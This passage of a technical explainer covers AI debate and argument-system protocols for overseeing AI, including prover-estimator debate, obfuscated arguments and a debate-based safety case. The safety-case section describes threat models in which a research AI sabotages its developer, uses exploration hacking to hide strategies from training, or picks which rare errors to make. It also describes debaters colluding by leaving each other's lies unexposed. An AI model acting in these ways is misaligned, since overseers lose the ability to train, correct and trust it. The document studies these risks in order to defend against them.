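5. *Consistency check.* A trusted source of randomness draws an answer for each sub-claim from Bob's estimates, and the agreed rule turns the answers into an outcome for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she gets the outcome minus p. If she said "too high", she gets p minus the outcome. If she said "about right", she gets nothing.
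6. *Choice.* Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p. The debate returns to step 2.
7. *Judgement.* After d splits, the claim is small enough for a person to judge. The judge's answer replaces the random outcome in the formula of step 5.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.3, but the claim is true in 80% of draws from his estimates for the sub-claims. If Alice has said "too low", she gains 0.5 on average, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

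The stakes rise with each round. If they quadruple each time and there are two splits, the opening is worth up to 1/64, the two consistency checks up to 1/16 and 1/4, and the final judgement up to 1. An honest Alice can therefore lose early rounds to a lying Bob and still come out ahead when the final round compares his estimates with the judge's answer.

The judge answers only one question in the debate. At that point, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the piece of evidence to be judged, so Alice can't adapt it to the question.

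Suppose an obfuscated argument has 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for its conclusion to follow. One is false, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He gives each sub-claim a probability of 0.99 and correlates them so that exactly one is false in every draw from their joint distribution. His estimates are consistent, so checking them for consistency doesn't help Alice.

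She then has to pick a sub-claim and bet that 0.99 is either too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. Under the older rules, where Bob had to pick the false sub-claim, she would have won 99 debates out of 100.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

The same estimates are also a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true, and Bob falsely gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each sub-claim 0.99, linked as before. His estimates are still consistent. Alice can pick any sub-claim and correctly say "too low", but she gains only 0.01. If the stakes grow by a factor of 4, an honest Bob would have had to let her win the opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625, so he loses less by lying.

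The argument is at fault, because tiny errors in its sub-claims can add up to a completely wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split of a claim into sub-claims *ρ-stable* if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities can change the claim's probability by at most ρε, however the errors are linked. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

| The claim is true if | Each sub-claim has 0.99, independently | Each sub-claim has 0.999, independently | Each has 0.99, with errors linked in the worst way | ρ |
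|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 sub-claims are true | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0 | 100 |
| at least 51 of the 100 are true | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.98 | 2 |

The table gives the resulting probability of the claim when all 100 sub-claims are true. In the first row, a difference of less than one percentage point per sub-claim decides whether the claim looks doubtful or likely, and few people could judge a sub-claim that precisely. In the second row, at least 50 sub-claims have to fail together to overturn the claim. If each fails 1% of the time, that can happen in at most 2% of cases.

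If only two thirds of the sub-claims are true, a majority claim has a ρ of about 4, because a quarter of the true ones would have to fail to overturn it.

Under the majority rule, if Bob wants a true conclusion to come out false in every draw, he has to lower the average probability of the sub-claims to 0.5 or less. Alice then picks one of the sub-claims with the lowest probability and gains at least 0.5 from the judge. With stakes that double each round, Bob would have saved only 0.25 by denying her the opening reward.

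Raising the stakes faster can also protect the argument that needs all 100 sub-claims. If the stakes grow by a factor of 100, the opening reward is only 0.0001, and Bob loses more by lying than he saves. But Alice can be sure of winning only that 0.0001, and each further split would divide it by another 100. An unstable argument therefore leaves almost no reward to train on.

### The two theorems

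In the revised proof, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Let V be Alice's total reward and n the length of the question. Alice is "limited" if she must choose her strategy from some fixed set, such as all models of a given size.

- *Completeness.* Suppose that for all but a fraction γ of questions, some limited Alice can answer the question and every sub-claim correctly, and that for all but a fraction γ, her splits are ρ-stable. Then a limited Alice has an honest strategy that guarantees, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an expected reward E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1). This holds against every Bob, including one with unlimited computation.
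- *Soundness.* For every strategy of a limited Alice and every η > 0, there is a Bob for whom, averaged over the questions, E[V] < Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. This Bob is a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations, of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²). Any of its operations may be a run of Alice's own strategy.

Soundness holds even if the splits are unstable and no one can answer the sub-claims. If Alice answers a tenth of the questions wrongly, a suitable Bob can limit her to 90% of the honest reward, plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to derive a result about training. If Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best reply, she earns the most reward by answering nearly all questions correctly, provided that she has stable arguments she understands for nearly all of them. Game theorists call this outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

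"About as much computation" describes how Bob's work grows with the size of the problem, and the actual factor can be enormous. For questions of 1,000 bits, with ten sub-claims per split, five splits and ρ = 4, the honest reward is 1/4,096. If η is 1% of that, the formula gives about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, ignoring the constant hidden in O(…). With 100 sub-claims per split, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10^90, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues require q to stay fixed as questions get longer.

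The reward is also a weak signal of honesty. In this example, an Alice who is always honest and one who lies on a tenth of the questions may differ by as little as 0.00002 in average reward, although the reward from the final judgement alone can be as high as 1.

### How Bob can do without the truth

The soundness proof has to show that Bob can produce good estimates for sub-claims he may be unable to answer. It does so by correcting an imaginary Bob step by step:

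1. Fix Alice's strategy. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a betting rule that makes a profit against his estimates, averaged over all the questions. Only rules that a small program can follow by running Alice's strategy a few times count.
3. If there is such a rule, shift Bob's estimates to remove its profit, and search again.
4. Stop when no rule makes more than a tiny average profit, δ.

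In the example with one hidden flaw, Bob starts by giving each sub-claim a probability of 0.5. Alice can say "too low" about any of them and gain 0.49 on average, so the procedure raises his estimates until they reach 0.99. If Alice could tell that flaws turn up more often in the last ten sub-claims, she could use that to gain more, and a further correction would adjust Bob's estimates to reflect the pattern. Once the procedure stops, his estimates may still be far from the truth, but only in ways Alice can't detect.

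The number of corrections depends on δ and on the number of possible answers, 2^q, but not on how hard the sub-claims are. Bob's circuit applies the corrections one after another, running Alice when a correction requires it. Computer scientists say his estimates are *indistinguishable* from the truth to Alice.

Step 2 relies on the liar's computation being limited. With unlimited computation, Alice could work out every sub-claim and exploit any estimate that differed from the truth, so Bob would need to know the truth too. Against a limited Alice, he needs only estimates that she can't exploit. In the factoring debate, Bob runs the fast primality test, gives "N is prime" a probability of 0, and gives each interval a small chance of containing a factor. Alice could exploit these estimates only if she knew something about where the factors are.

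However, the procedure needs the right answers, since nobody can tell without them whether a betting rule makes a profit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the procedure "cannot be run", because finding those answers could take exponential time. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him.

### How close this comes to an argument system

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate, like that of an argument system, depends on a limit on the liar's computation, but it doesn't also require some problem to be hard. In Kilian's protocol, a cheating prover could deceive the verifier if someone found a fast way to compute hash collisions. In prover-estimator debate, if Alice learned to factor large numbers, Bob could factor them too by running Alice. The theorem compares the two debaters only with each other, so it needs no assumption about which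 problems are hard for them.

In other respects the guarantee is weaker than computational soundness. Kilian's verifier follows one fixed procedure that works against every limited prover, whereas the proof constructs Bob for one particular Alice. If she changes her strategy, his old estimates may no longer be good enough. Computational soundness also protects the verifier in each conversation. Prover-estimator debate only lowers a liar's average reward over many questions, so the result of a single debate is only weak evidence about whether Alice's answer is true.

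The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* penalises overly delicate cases and removes these weaknesses without limiting the liar. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the agreed rule and Alice's stated answers. His strategy is the same whoever Alice is, and it works on every individual question if the debaters repeat the debate often enough. Each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. According to the paper, this should make training much more stable.

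This protocol covers exactly the same problems as prover-estimator debate, those with sufficiently stable splits. Honest debate on these problems therefore depends on the stability of the arguments, not on a limit on the liar's computation.

### Does obfuscation now threaten only honest arguments?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where several researchers questioned how much it achieved. Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the problem. She also called the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading.

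Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked why, since the theorem seemed to show that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. That is, an honest debater may fail to win with a true claim, but a liar can no longer win with a false one. Barnes replied that she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is keeping the honest arguments, and she thought the new protocol did not solve her original examples.

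Their positions are compatible. The theorem goes further than ignoring suspicious arguments, because it gives Bob a defence against every false case even if nobody recognises the obfuscation. But it does not solve the problem for the honest arguments that concerned Barnes. If an honest Alice's argument needs all 100 of its sub-claims, she still can't count on a useful reward.

Barnes would prefer a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was, if it had one. They would know this for the proof behind the primality test, for example, but not for the list of intervals without factors. Such a protocol could accept large and unstable arguments from debaters who understand them. Irving agreed with her assessment and added that most later debate experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

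Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary "for usefulness, but not for safety". An exception arises when a debater tries to make an unstable argument stable. If several independent pieces of evidence bear on each question for the judge, the debater might replace each single judgement with a majority vote, so that a few mistakes no longer matter. But the protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the vote may settle on a wrong answer, and an honest debate would then end with that answer.

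Studies that all use the same faulty data set can be wrong together, and adding 500 more to the first 50 would not help. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note, shows that if the errors in every pair of pieces of evidence have a correlation of only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. Checking each piece on its own would reveal nothing unusual.

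### Do honest arguments have stable forms?

Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was responding to the first version of the paper, which required errors to shrink at each level. The revised definition lets them grow by a factor of ρ, so it admits more arguments in principle, but the reward is smaller when ρ is large, and long proofs remain impractical.

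Irving also required that the argument be compact and that Alice know the answers to her sub-claims. Without the last condition, stability would be easy to achieve. Alice could rewrite a computation in an algebraic form that spreads any error over many places, much as a PCP does. Her sub-claims would then have plenty of evidence, but she might be unable to calculate the values they concern.

Nobody has measured how often real arguments meet all three requirements. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument for the translation that a person could follow. She also acknowledged that such cases might be rare, and that the people in her physics debates might have built more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

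Pfau suggested a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of theorem X and debate whether it uses theorem Y. A liar could offer a different correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau noted that it is hard to say what would count as independent evidence in this test.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two evenly matched debaters with the same rules of thumb. He suggested letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or her context, so she can't hide what she knows.

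### Would training find the estimator?

Pfau also asked whether showing only that an efficient Bob exists might be too weak a result to matter in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats the claim that training would succeed as a separate one that a developer would have to support. It notes that algorithms can solve simple games of this kind quickly when they can list all the strategies in a table, but nobody can do that for large neural networks. It calls the results on simple games weak evidence that ordinary training would succeed, and leaves open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can construct the debaters.

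The only attempt to train models with the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to debate multiple-choice questions on passages of up to several thousand words. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. After about 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover had hardly changed, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

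The estimator even had an easier task than it would in the actual protocol, because Guan and Hou trained it on the right answer to each sub-claim, which nobody would have in a debate on a hard question. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, and say it does not refute the theory. Their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a simpler one, that the models were too weak to split a question sensibly. They did not test obfuscated arguments.

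Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. They also suggest that developers can use Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked, because it falls below a known level if she has no stable arguments. But a high reward may mean either that Alice is honest or that Bob has not yet learned to estimate well.

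### What a safety case would still need

The safety case is about an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. A developer would have to show that training had reached an equilibrium of the debate game, that the system is nearly always right in such an equilibrium, that it stays that accurate in use, and that its remaining errors can't cause a disaster. Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the second claim, and even for that claim the safety case leaves a blank where the evidence that the relevant questions are stable would go.

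For the first claim, the largest gap is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed check is to stop training Alice but keep training Bob against her. If her reward then falls sharply, Bob had not been playing his best reply, and her earlier reward was not evidence that she was honest.

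The second claim has another gap, because prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination. Alice could therefore exploit ambiguous words, as the human debaters did. The designers of prover-estimator debate hope that a later protocol can combine it with cross-examination.

The last two claims are needed because the theorem holds only on average. A system that is right 99.9% of the time could still do great harm if it chose which 0.1% to get wrong. The safety case therefore covers only settings where a small number of errors can't be disastrous. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, training continues throughout, and the developer resets the data centre after each task. Before anyone uses a research paper the system has written, another model trained to check such papers debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time.

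## Why do argument systems break down when a human judges the steps?

Argument systems such as Kilian's need the full code of the computation they check, and nobody has the code for a person's judgement. If some steps depend on what a person would say, the prover can't encode the computation so that a single error shows up almost everywhere in the encoding. Without this obstacle, an argument system would be a simpler way than debate to supervise an AI system, because it would require training only one model instead of two evenly matched opponents.

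### Turning logic into arithmetic

Most PCPs start by rewriting a computation as polynomials. So does the protocol by which a single prover can convince a verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rules are:

- "x and y" becomes xy.
- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

The polynomials give the same results as the logic when every input is 0 or 1. They also have values at all other numbers, and the verifier uses those values to catch lies.

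Suppose the prover claims that "x and not y" is true for exactly one of the four combinations of x and y. The statement becomes x(1 − y), and the claim is that its four values add up to 1. The two parties check this one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds the polynomial for y = 0 to the polynomial for y = 1 and sends the result, which is x. The verifier checks that this adds up to 1 over x = 0 and x = 1. It then picks a random number for x, say 3, where the prover's formula has the value 3.
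2. The prover puts x = 3 into the polynomial and sends 3(1 − y). The verifier checks that this adds up to 3 over y = 0 and y = 1. It then picks a random number for y, say 5, where the formula has the value −12.
3. The verifier puts x = 3 and y = 5 into x(1 − y) itself, also gets −12, and accepts.

A prover who claims a total of 2 has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 2x. The verifier accepts only straight lines here, and two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost always gives the wrong value at a random x. At x = 3 it gives 6 instead of 3. The prover then needs another false line to defend the 6, and the verifier's own calculation at the end will almost certainly contradict it. With 100 variables, the verifier needs about 100 such steps instead of checking 2^100 combinations.

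Now suppose a person decides part of the statement. Let H(y) be 1 if the person answers "yes" to question y and 0 if they answer "no". The statement "x and H(y)" becomes x·H(y), and in the last step the verifier needs H(5). The person can't supply this value, because only y = 0 and y = 1 stand for questions.

The verifier could draw a straight line through the two real answers, which gives H(5) = 5·H(1) − 4·H(0), but it would have to ask both questions. If questions are n bits long, there are 2^n of them, and the value at a random point depends on the answers to all of them. Even for 20-bit questions, which are shorter than three letters of text, the verifier would need over a million answers. The rule 1 − y doesn't have this problem, because anyone can evaluate it at 5 directly.

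The earlier toy PCP, in which the verifier adds up a random half of the equations, fails for a related reason. Suppose a record contains 1,000 human judgements, each giving an equation that says an entry in the record equals the person's answer. To add up a random half of these equations, the verifier has to ask a person about 500 questions. The prover can still commit to its record with a Merkle root, but the verifier no longer has a quick way to test it.

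### Why debate still works

In complexity theory, a result *relativises* if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover does not relativise. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that it fails for almost every oracle, meaning that it fails with probability 1 if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers.

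Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether an odd number of the n-bit questions to the oracle have the answer "yes". A computer can solve it with very little memory by asking the questions in turn and remembering only whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd. A polynomial-time verifier can't ask all 2^n questions. If n = 100 and the verifier asks a million questions, the chance that a randomly chosen question is among them is about one in 10^24. Reversing the oracle's answer to that question would change the correct verdict, but the prover could send the same messages and the verifier would almost certainly reach the same decision. The verifier must therefore be wrong in one of the two cases, however powerful the prover is.

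Two debaters can settle the same problem by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single question, which the judge puts to the oracle. The debaters need enormous computing power, but nobody needs to know how the oracle works. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) states that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, whichever oracle is used, provided the judge may read the whole debate.

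Without an oracle, the judge needs to read only a constant number of bits of a suitably encoded debate. But Russell and Sundaram proved that with almost every oracle, even n^k bits are too few, for any fixed k. In the hard case they constructed, the decisive question to the oracle is longer than the text the judge may read.

### A test for research on AI safety

Debate theorems, including those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and the more recent *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, treat human judgement as an oracle. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute concluded from this that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety (quoted by Chen and colleagues).

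The team offered this rule as a heuristic. It had not defined exactly which results fail to relativise, and it said that a method that broke the rule could be welcome, because such methods are often more powerful. The rule is meant for settings where the verifier is a person or something similarly hard to formalise, so it doesn't apply where a program can check the answer. Satisfying the rule is also not enough. A single shared oracle represents human intuition but not the models' own, so the work on obfuscated arguments used a second oracle for the debaters.

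Modelling a person as an oracle also leaves out human error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, but a human reviewer may make mistakes.

Bennett and Gill conjectured that whatever holds for almost every oracle also holds for ordinary computation. Chang and colleagues refuted this by showing that a single prover falls short of PSPACE with almost every oracle, even though it reaches PSPACE without one. Results that use random oracles are therefore a poor guide to what is possible when the code is available, but they are more informative about methods that have to treat part of the task as a black box.

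### No succinct argument for random answers

The results of the 1990s concern proofs with statistical soundness, so an argument system might still have succeeded where proofs failed. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, ruled this out for random oracles. (ROM stands for the random oracle model, and the paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025.)

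In this model, the prover, the verifier and the program whose result they are checking can all query the same random oracle. The requirements on the argument system are weak. It may reject correct results up to a third of the time and accept wrong ones up to a third of the time, the prover and verifier may exchange many messages, and it only has to resist cheaters that run in polynomial time. Even so, it can't do much better than the obvious methods. Here t is the number of steps the program takes, and o(t) is any amount whose ratio to t goes to zero as t grows.

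| Claim | Obvious method | What no argument system can achieve for every such claim |
|---|---|---|
| A t-step program gives a certain result | The verifier runs the program and asks up to t questions | A verifier that asks only o(t) questions, even with messages much longer than t |
| A t-step program would accept some witness | The prover sends the witness, up to t bits | A prover that sends only o(t) bits, even if the verifier asks many more than t questions |

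The proof of the first row again uses a claim that a single answer can overturn. Suppose the claim is that an odd number of 1,000 particular questions have the answer "yes". The honest prover always convinces the verifier when this is true, and the verifier asks at most ten of the questions. A dishonest prover can then defend the claim when it is false:

1. It picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer. With that answer reversed, the claim would be true.
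2. It runs the honest prover's program and supplies the reversed answer whenever the program asks that question. Its messages are exactly those an honest prover would send if the oracle really had given that answer.
3. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking the same question, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 100.

A random oracle with one answer reversed is as random as before, so the verifier has no other clue that the claim is false and accepts it at least 99% of the time.

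This cheating prover does practically no more work than the honest one. It doesn't have to find a hash collision or solve any other hard problem, so limiting its computation doesn't protect the verifier as it does in Kilian's protocol. Chen and colleagues describe a similar intuition, that if the output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check every answer. One of their examples is a long legal contract that is acceptable only if a person would approve each passage.

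In doubly-efficient debate, Bob would point out the reversed answer and the judge would ask one question. A lone verifier could run Bob's program itself, but it would have to ask all 1,000 questions. The theorem does not rule out single-prover systems for computations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues have built such systems.

In Kilian's protocol, the main saving is that the prover sends a message far shorter than the witness. The second row of the table rules this out. Suppose a witness has 1,000 bits and is valid only if the oracle gives the right answers to 1,000 questions built from it. A prover who sends 100 bits has 2^100 possible messages. If the verifier makes no random choices and asks roughly a million questions after each message, then across all possible messages its questions can cover at most about 2^120 of the 2^1,000 possible witnesses.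 For almost every possible witness, no 100-bit message would make the verifier check it.

Cryptographers had long expected a result like this. Chiesa and Liu (2020) had shown that useful PCPs don't exist for computations that query a random oracle, and the known argument systems in this model are built from PCPs. But the absence of PCPs doesn't prove that argument systems are impossible, because with a different kind of oracle, argument systems exist even though PCPs do not.

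### Oracles with more structure

In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner used an oracle that is a random low-degree polynomial. At inputs made of 0s and 1s, it behaves like an ordinary random oracle, but anyone can also query it at other numbers. They built a succinct argument system for all NP computations that query this oracle, assuming collision-resistant hash functions exist.

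In the earlier example, the verifier could now ask for H(5). Since H(5) = 5·H(1) − 4·H(0), a mistake in either answer would change the result, so this one query tests both. More generally, the prover can combine its claims about many answers into one polynomial, which the verifier tests at a random point. Reversing a single answer no longer works, because two different polynomials of low degree differ at almost every point.

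A single query at an unusual point can also give information that would otherwise take an enormous number of ordinary queries. For example, if the polynomial has degree one in each of m variables, its value where every variable is 1/2 is the average of all 2^m ordinary answers. Access to such points makes the older protocol work again. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner note that a single prover can handle PSPACE computations with any oracle if the verifier can query a polynomial that extends the oracle.

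Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that polynomials could help with databases, such as a copy of the web, because anyone can extend a table of 0s and 1s to a polynomial. Their verifier then makes a single query to the extended database, even if one wrong entry would change the result of the computation. But the answer to that query can depend on every entry, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to compute it.

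People can't answer questions at in-between points, but their answers aren't random either. Barbara and colleagues place oracles on a scale from easy to hard to predict. If an oracle is easy to predict, the parties can learn its answers, replace the oracle with code and use an ordinary argument system. Random oracles are the hardest to predict. Researchers don't yet know which oracles between these two extremes allow succinct arguments.

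Human judgement is more predictable than coin tosses, so the theorem does not prove that argument systems must fail with real people, but it implies that any system that succeeds must exploit some regularity in how people judge or in the task. For example, a developer could train a model to predict a person's answers and prove claims about that model's code. The proof would only show what the predictor answers, so a dishonest prover could look for a computation that depends on a question where the predictor and the person disagree.

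### When a program can check the answer

Some tasks need no human judge. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed program. The program's soundness holds for every question and every model, even one with unlimited computation, but the model's ability to produce proofs is guaranteed only on average. An accepted proof directly supports a particular answer, whereas a user learns little about that answer from knowing that the model is right 90% of the time.

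They tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 2,173 and 82 is 41, the model supplies the multipliers 1 and −26. The verifier checks that 41 divides both numbers and that 1 × 2,173 − 26 × 82 = 41. Any number that divides both 2,173 and 82 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 41, so no common divisor can be larger than 41.

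| Training method | Correct answers | Answers correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, the model got nearly all the answers right but could prove only about three fifths of them. Micali requires that proving take about as much computation as deciding. This guarantees that the prover has enough computing power to find a proof, but a trained model still has to learn to produce it. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm for this problem closed most of the gap. Training on examples with these steps was also faster than training with rewards, taking 100,000 rounds instead of about four million.

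The experiment was tiny, but training with rewards from a checking program soon spread to full-scale language models under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Amit and colleagues consider it an implementation of their method. Such rewards often come from comparing the model's answer with a known one, which is possible only in training, but a self-proving model also lets the user check answers to new questions. Models that write proofs for a formal checker such as Lean also count as self-proving.

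*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on a hand-written verifier. For greatest common divisors, that takes a few lines of code. For the earlier example of a review of caffeine research, someone would have to write a program that recognises a "clear" methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an oracle to represent that judgement.

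## When can one prover with an argument system replace the second debater?

A single prover is enough when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. Chen and colleagues built an argument system for such tasks in July 2026. The prover commits to every judgement the task needs, and the verifier asks a person about a few at random. If a false result requires thousands of false judgements, the checks will probably find one, so the verifier doesn't need an opponent to point out the errors.

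### The case against debate

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They find the need for a truthful model especially worrying. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any AI model.

The objection applies to some forms of debate more than others. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation, so the two sides don't have to be equally powerful. But one of them has to look for the false step and report it. Training is supposed to produce such a debater, because exposing a lie wins the debate. If it produces two models that don't expose each other's lies, the judge will unknowingly accept false answers.

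Failed training does less harm with a single prover. The protocol protects the verifier against false claims however the prover behaves, as long as the prover's computation is limited. Only the acceptance of true claims depends on the prover being honest and competent, so if it is badly trained, the developer mainly loses some correct answers.

Dropping the second debater without adding such a protocol gives worse results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments on *consultancy*, in which one model or person argues for an answer and responds to a judge's questions. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Consultants don't have to commit to a full record that the judge can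 sample.

### Robust computations

As in doubly-efficient debate, the task is a program that sometimes uses a person's answer to a yes-or-no question, and an oracle represents the person. The program is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If ε = 0.01 and the oracle gives a million answers, the output must stay the same when up to 10,000 of them are wrong.

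An early answer may determine which questions the program asks later. The definition counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the program actually asked, so if one false answer leads to 1,000 different questions, all answered correctly, that counts as a single error. A program whose result depends on one early judgement is therefore not robust, however many questions follow.

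Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could change would mean little. But they require it for every input, which rules out even a simple majority vote if some inputs lead to a close result. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand, but the verifier may still not know in advance whether the vote will be close.

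For a vote, the prover can remove this uncertainty by claiming a margin as well as a result. For example, if it claims that at least 600,000 of a million judgements are "yes" and the true number is 500,000 or less, at least 100,000 of its answers are wrong.

### The protocol

The argument system for robust programs has five steps:

1. *Keys.* The verifier picks the hash functions at random.
2. *Root.* The prover runs the program and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It builds a Merkle tree over the list and sends the root.
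3. *Proof.* The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this root, and that the program asks exactly these questions and produces the claimed result when it receives these answers.
4. *Openings.* The verifier picks 2/ε positions in the list at random, and the prover opens them.
5. *Human check.* The verifier puts the opened questions to a person and accepts only if every answer matches.

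Kilian's protocol works here because the claim in step 3 involves no human judgement. A computer could check it by running the program and reading each answer from the list instead of asking a person. The prover can encode this part as a PCP, which exposes even a single wrong step in the program's own calculations. The person is needed only in step 5, to find out whether the answers on the list are true.

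Step 3 needs knowledge soundness for the same reason the earlier stored-database example did. Many lists share the same root, so with only ordinary soundness, a prover could commit to the true list, pass every human check, and still prove that *some* list with that root leads to the false result.

With knowledge soundness, the prover must actually hold the list the proof is about. If it then opened different answers in step 4, the two sets of answers would reveal a hash collision, which a limited prover can't find.

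### How many judgements a person has to check

With ε = 0.01 and a million judgements, a false result requires more than 10,000 false answers. The verifier checks 200 positions, and the probability that it misses all the false answers is at most 0.99^200, or about 0.13. To this the prover can add only a negligible chance of finding a collision. The published theorem rounds the total up to 1/2 per run. Repeating the protocol with fresh random choices quickly reduces the error:

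| Runs | Judgements checked | Chance that a false result passes every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.000000002 |

Opening 2,000 positions in a single run would work equally well and save nine repetitions of Kilian's protocol.

The number of checks depends on ε, not on the size of the task, so a task with a billion judgements would also need only 200 checks per run. At one minute each, 200 judgements take a little over three hours, while a million would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

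These figures assume that an honest prover is never wrong about what the person would say. In the theorem, the prover can query the oracle, but a real model would have to predict the person's answers. If it gets one in 200 wrong, it has a 37% chance of passing 200 checks. Its result would still be correct, since the program tolerates twice as many errors, but the verifier rejects after a single mismatch.

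A rule that allows some mismatches would help. Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 judgements and the verifier checks 2,000. On average, an honest model will have about two mismatches, while a prover with a false result will have at least 20. If the verifier allows up to eight, it will reject an honest model or accept a false result less than 1% of the time, provided that the person checking the answers makes no mistakes.

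### What the limit on the prover saves

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that remain sound against a prover with unlimited computation. Such a prover could find hash collisions, so a Merkle root would not bind it to the list it chose. The verifier instead tests the true list of questions and answers, which the input and the oracle determine.

In the simpler version, no question depends on an earlier answer. The two parties run an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads a long input in only a few places and must reject it only if it is far from every acceptable input. Here the input is the true list. If the claimed result is false, robustness guarantees that the true list differs in many places from every list that would produce that result.

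The verifier doesn't have the true list, so the prover supplies the few entries the verifier needs. A person checks the answers in those entries. The verifier uses the GKR protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer, to confirm that the program generates those questions at those positions.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, the GKR protocol alone can't confirm the questions, because working them out requires the oracle. The program then has several levels of questions, and the parties need a proof of proximity for each level. The prover first sends a *checksum* of each level's part of the list. Two different lists that are both close to the same list always have different checksums, so this commitment doesn't depend on assuming that some problem is hard to solve.

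But the checksums are long. For a million questions of 1,000 bits each and ε = 0.01, the length Chen and colleagues suggest comes to about 100 megabytes per level. The questions themselves would take 125 megabytes, while a Merkle root takes only 32 bytes.

The next table shows how resource use grows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of judgements, d the number of levels, and D the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. The last row is for the rewinding protocol of Guan and colleagues, in which the verifier restores the prover's saved state before each question.

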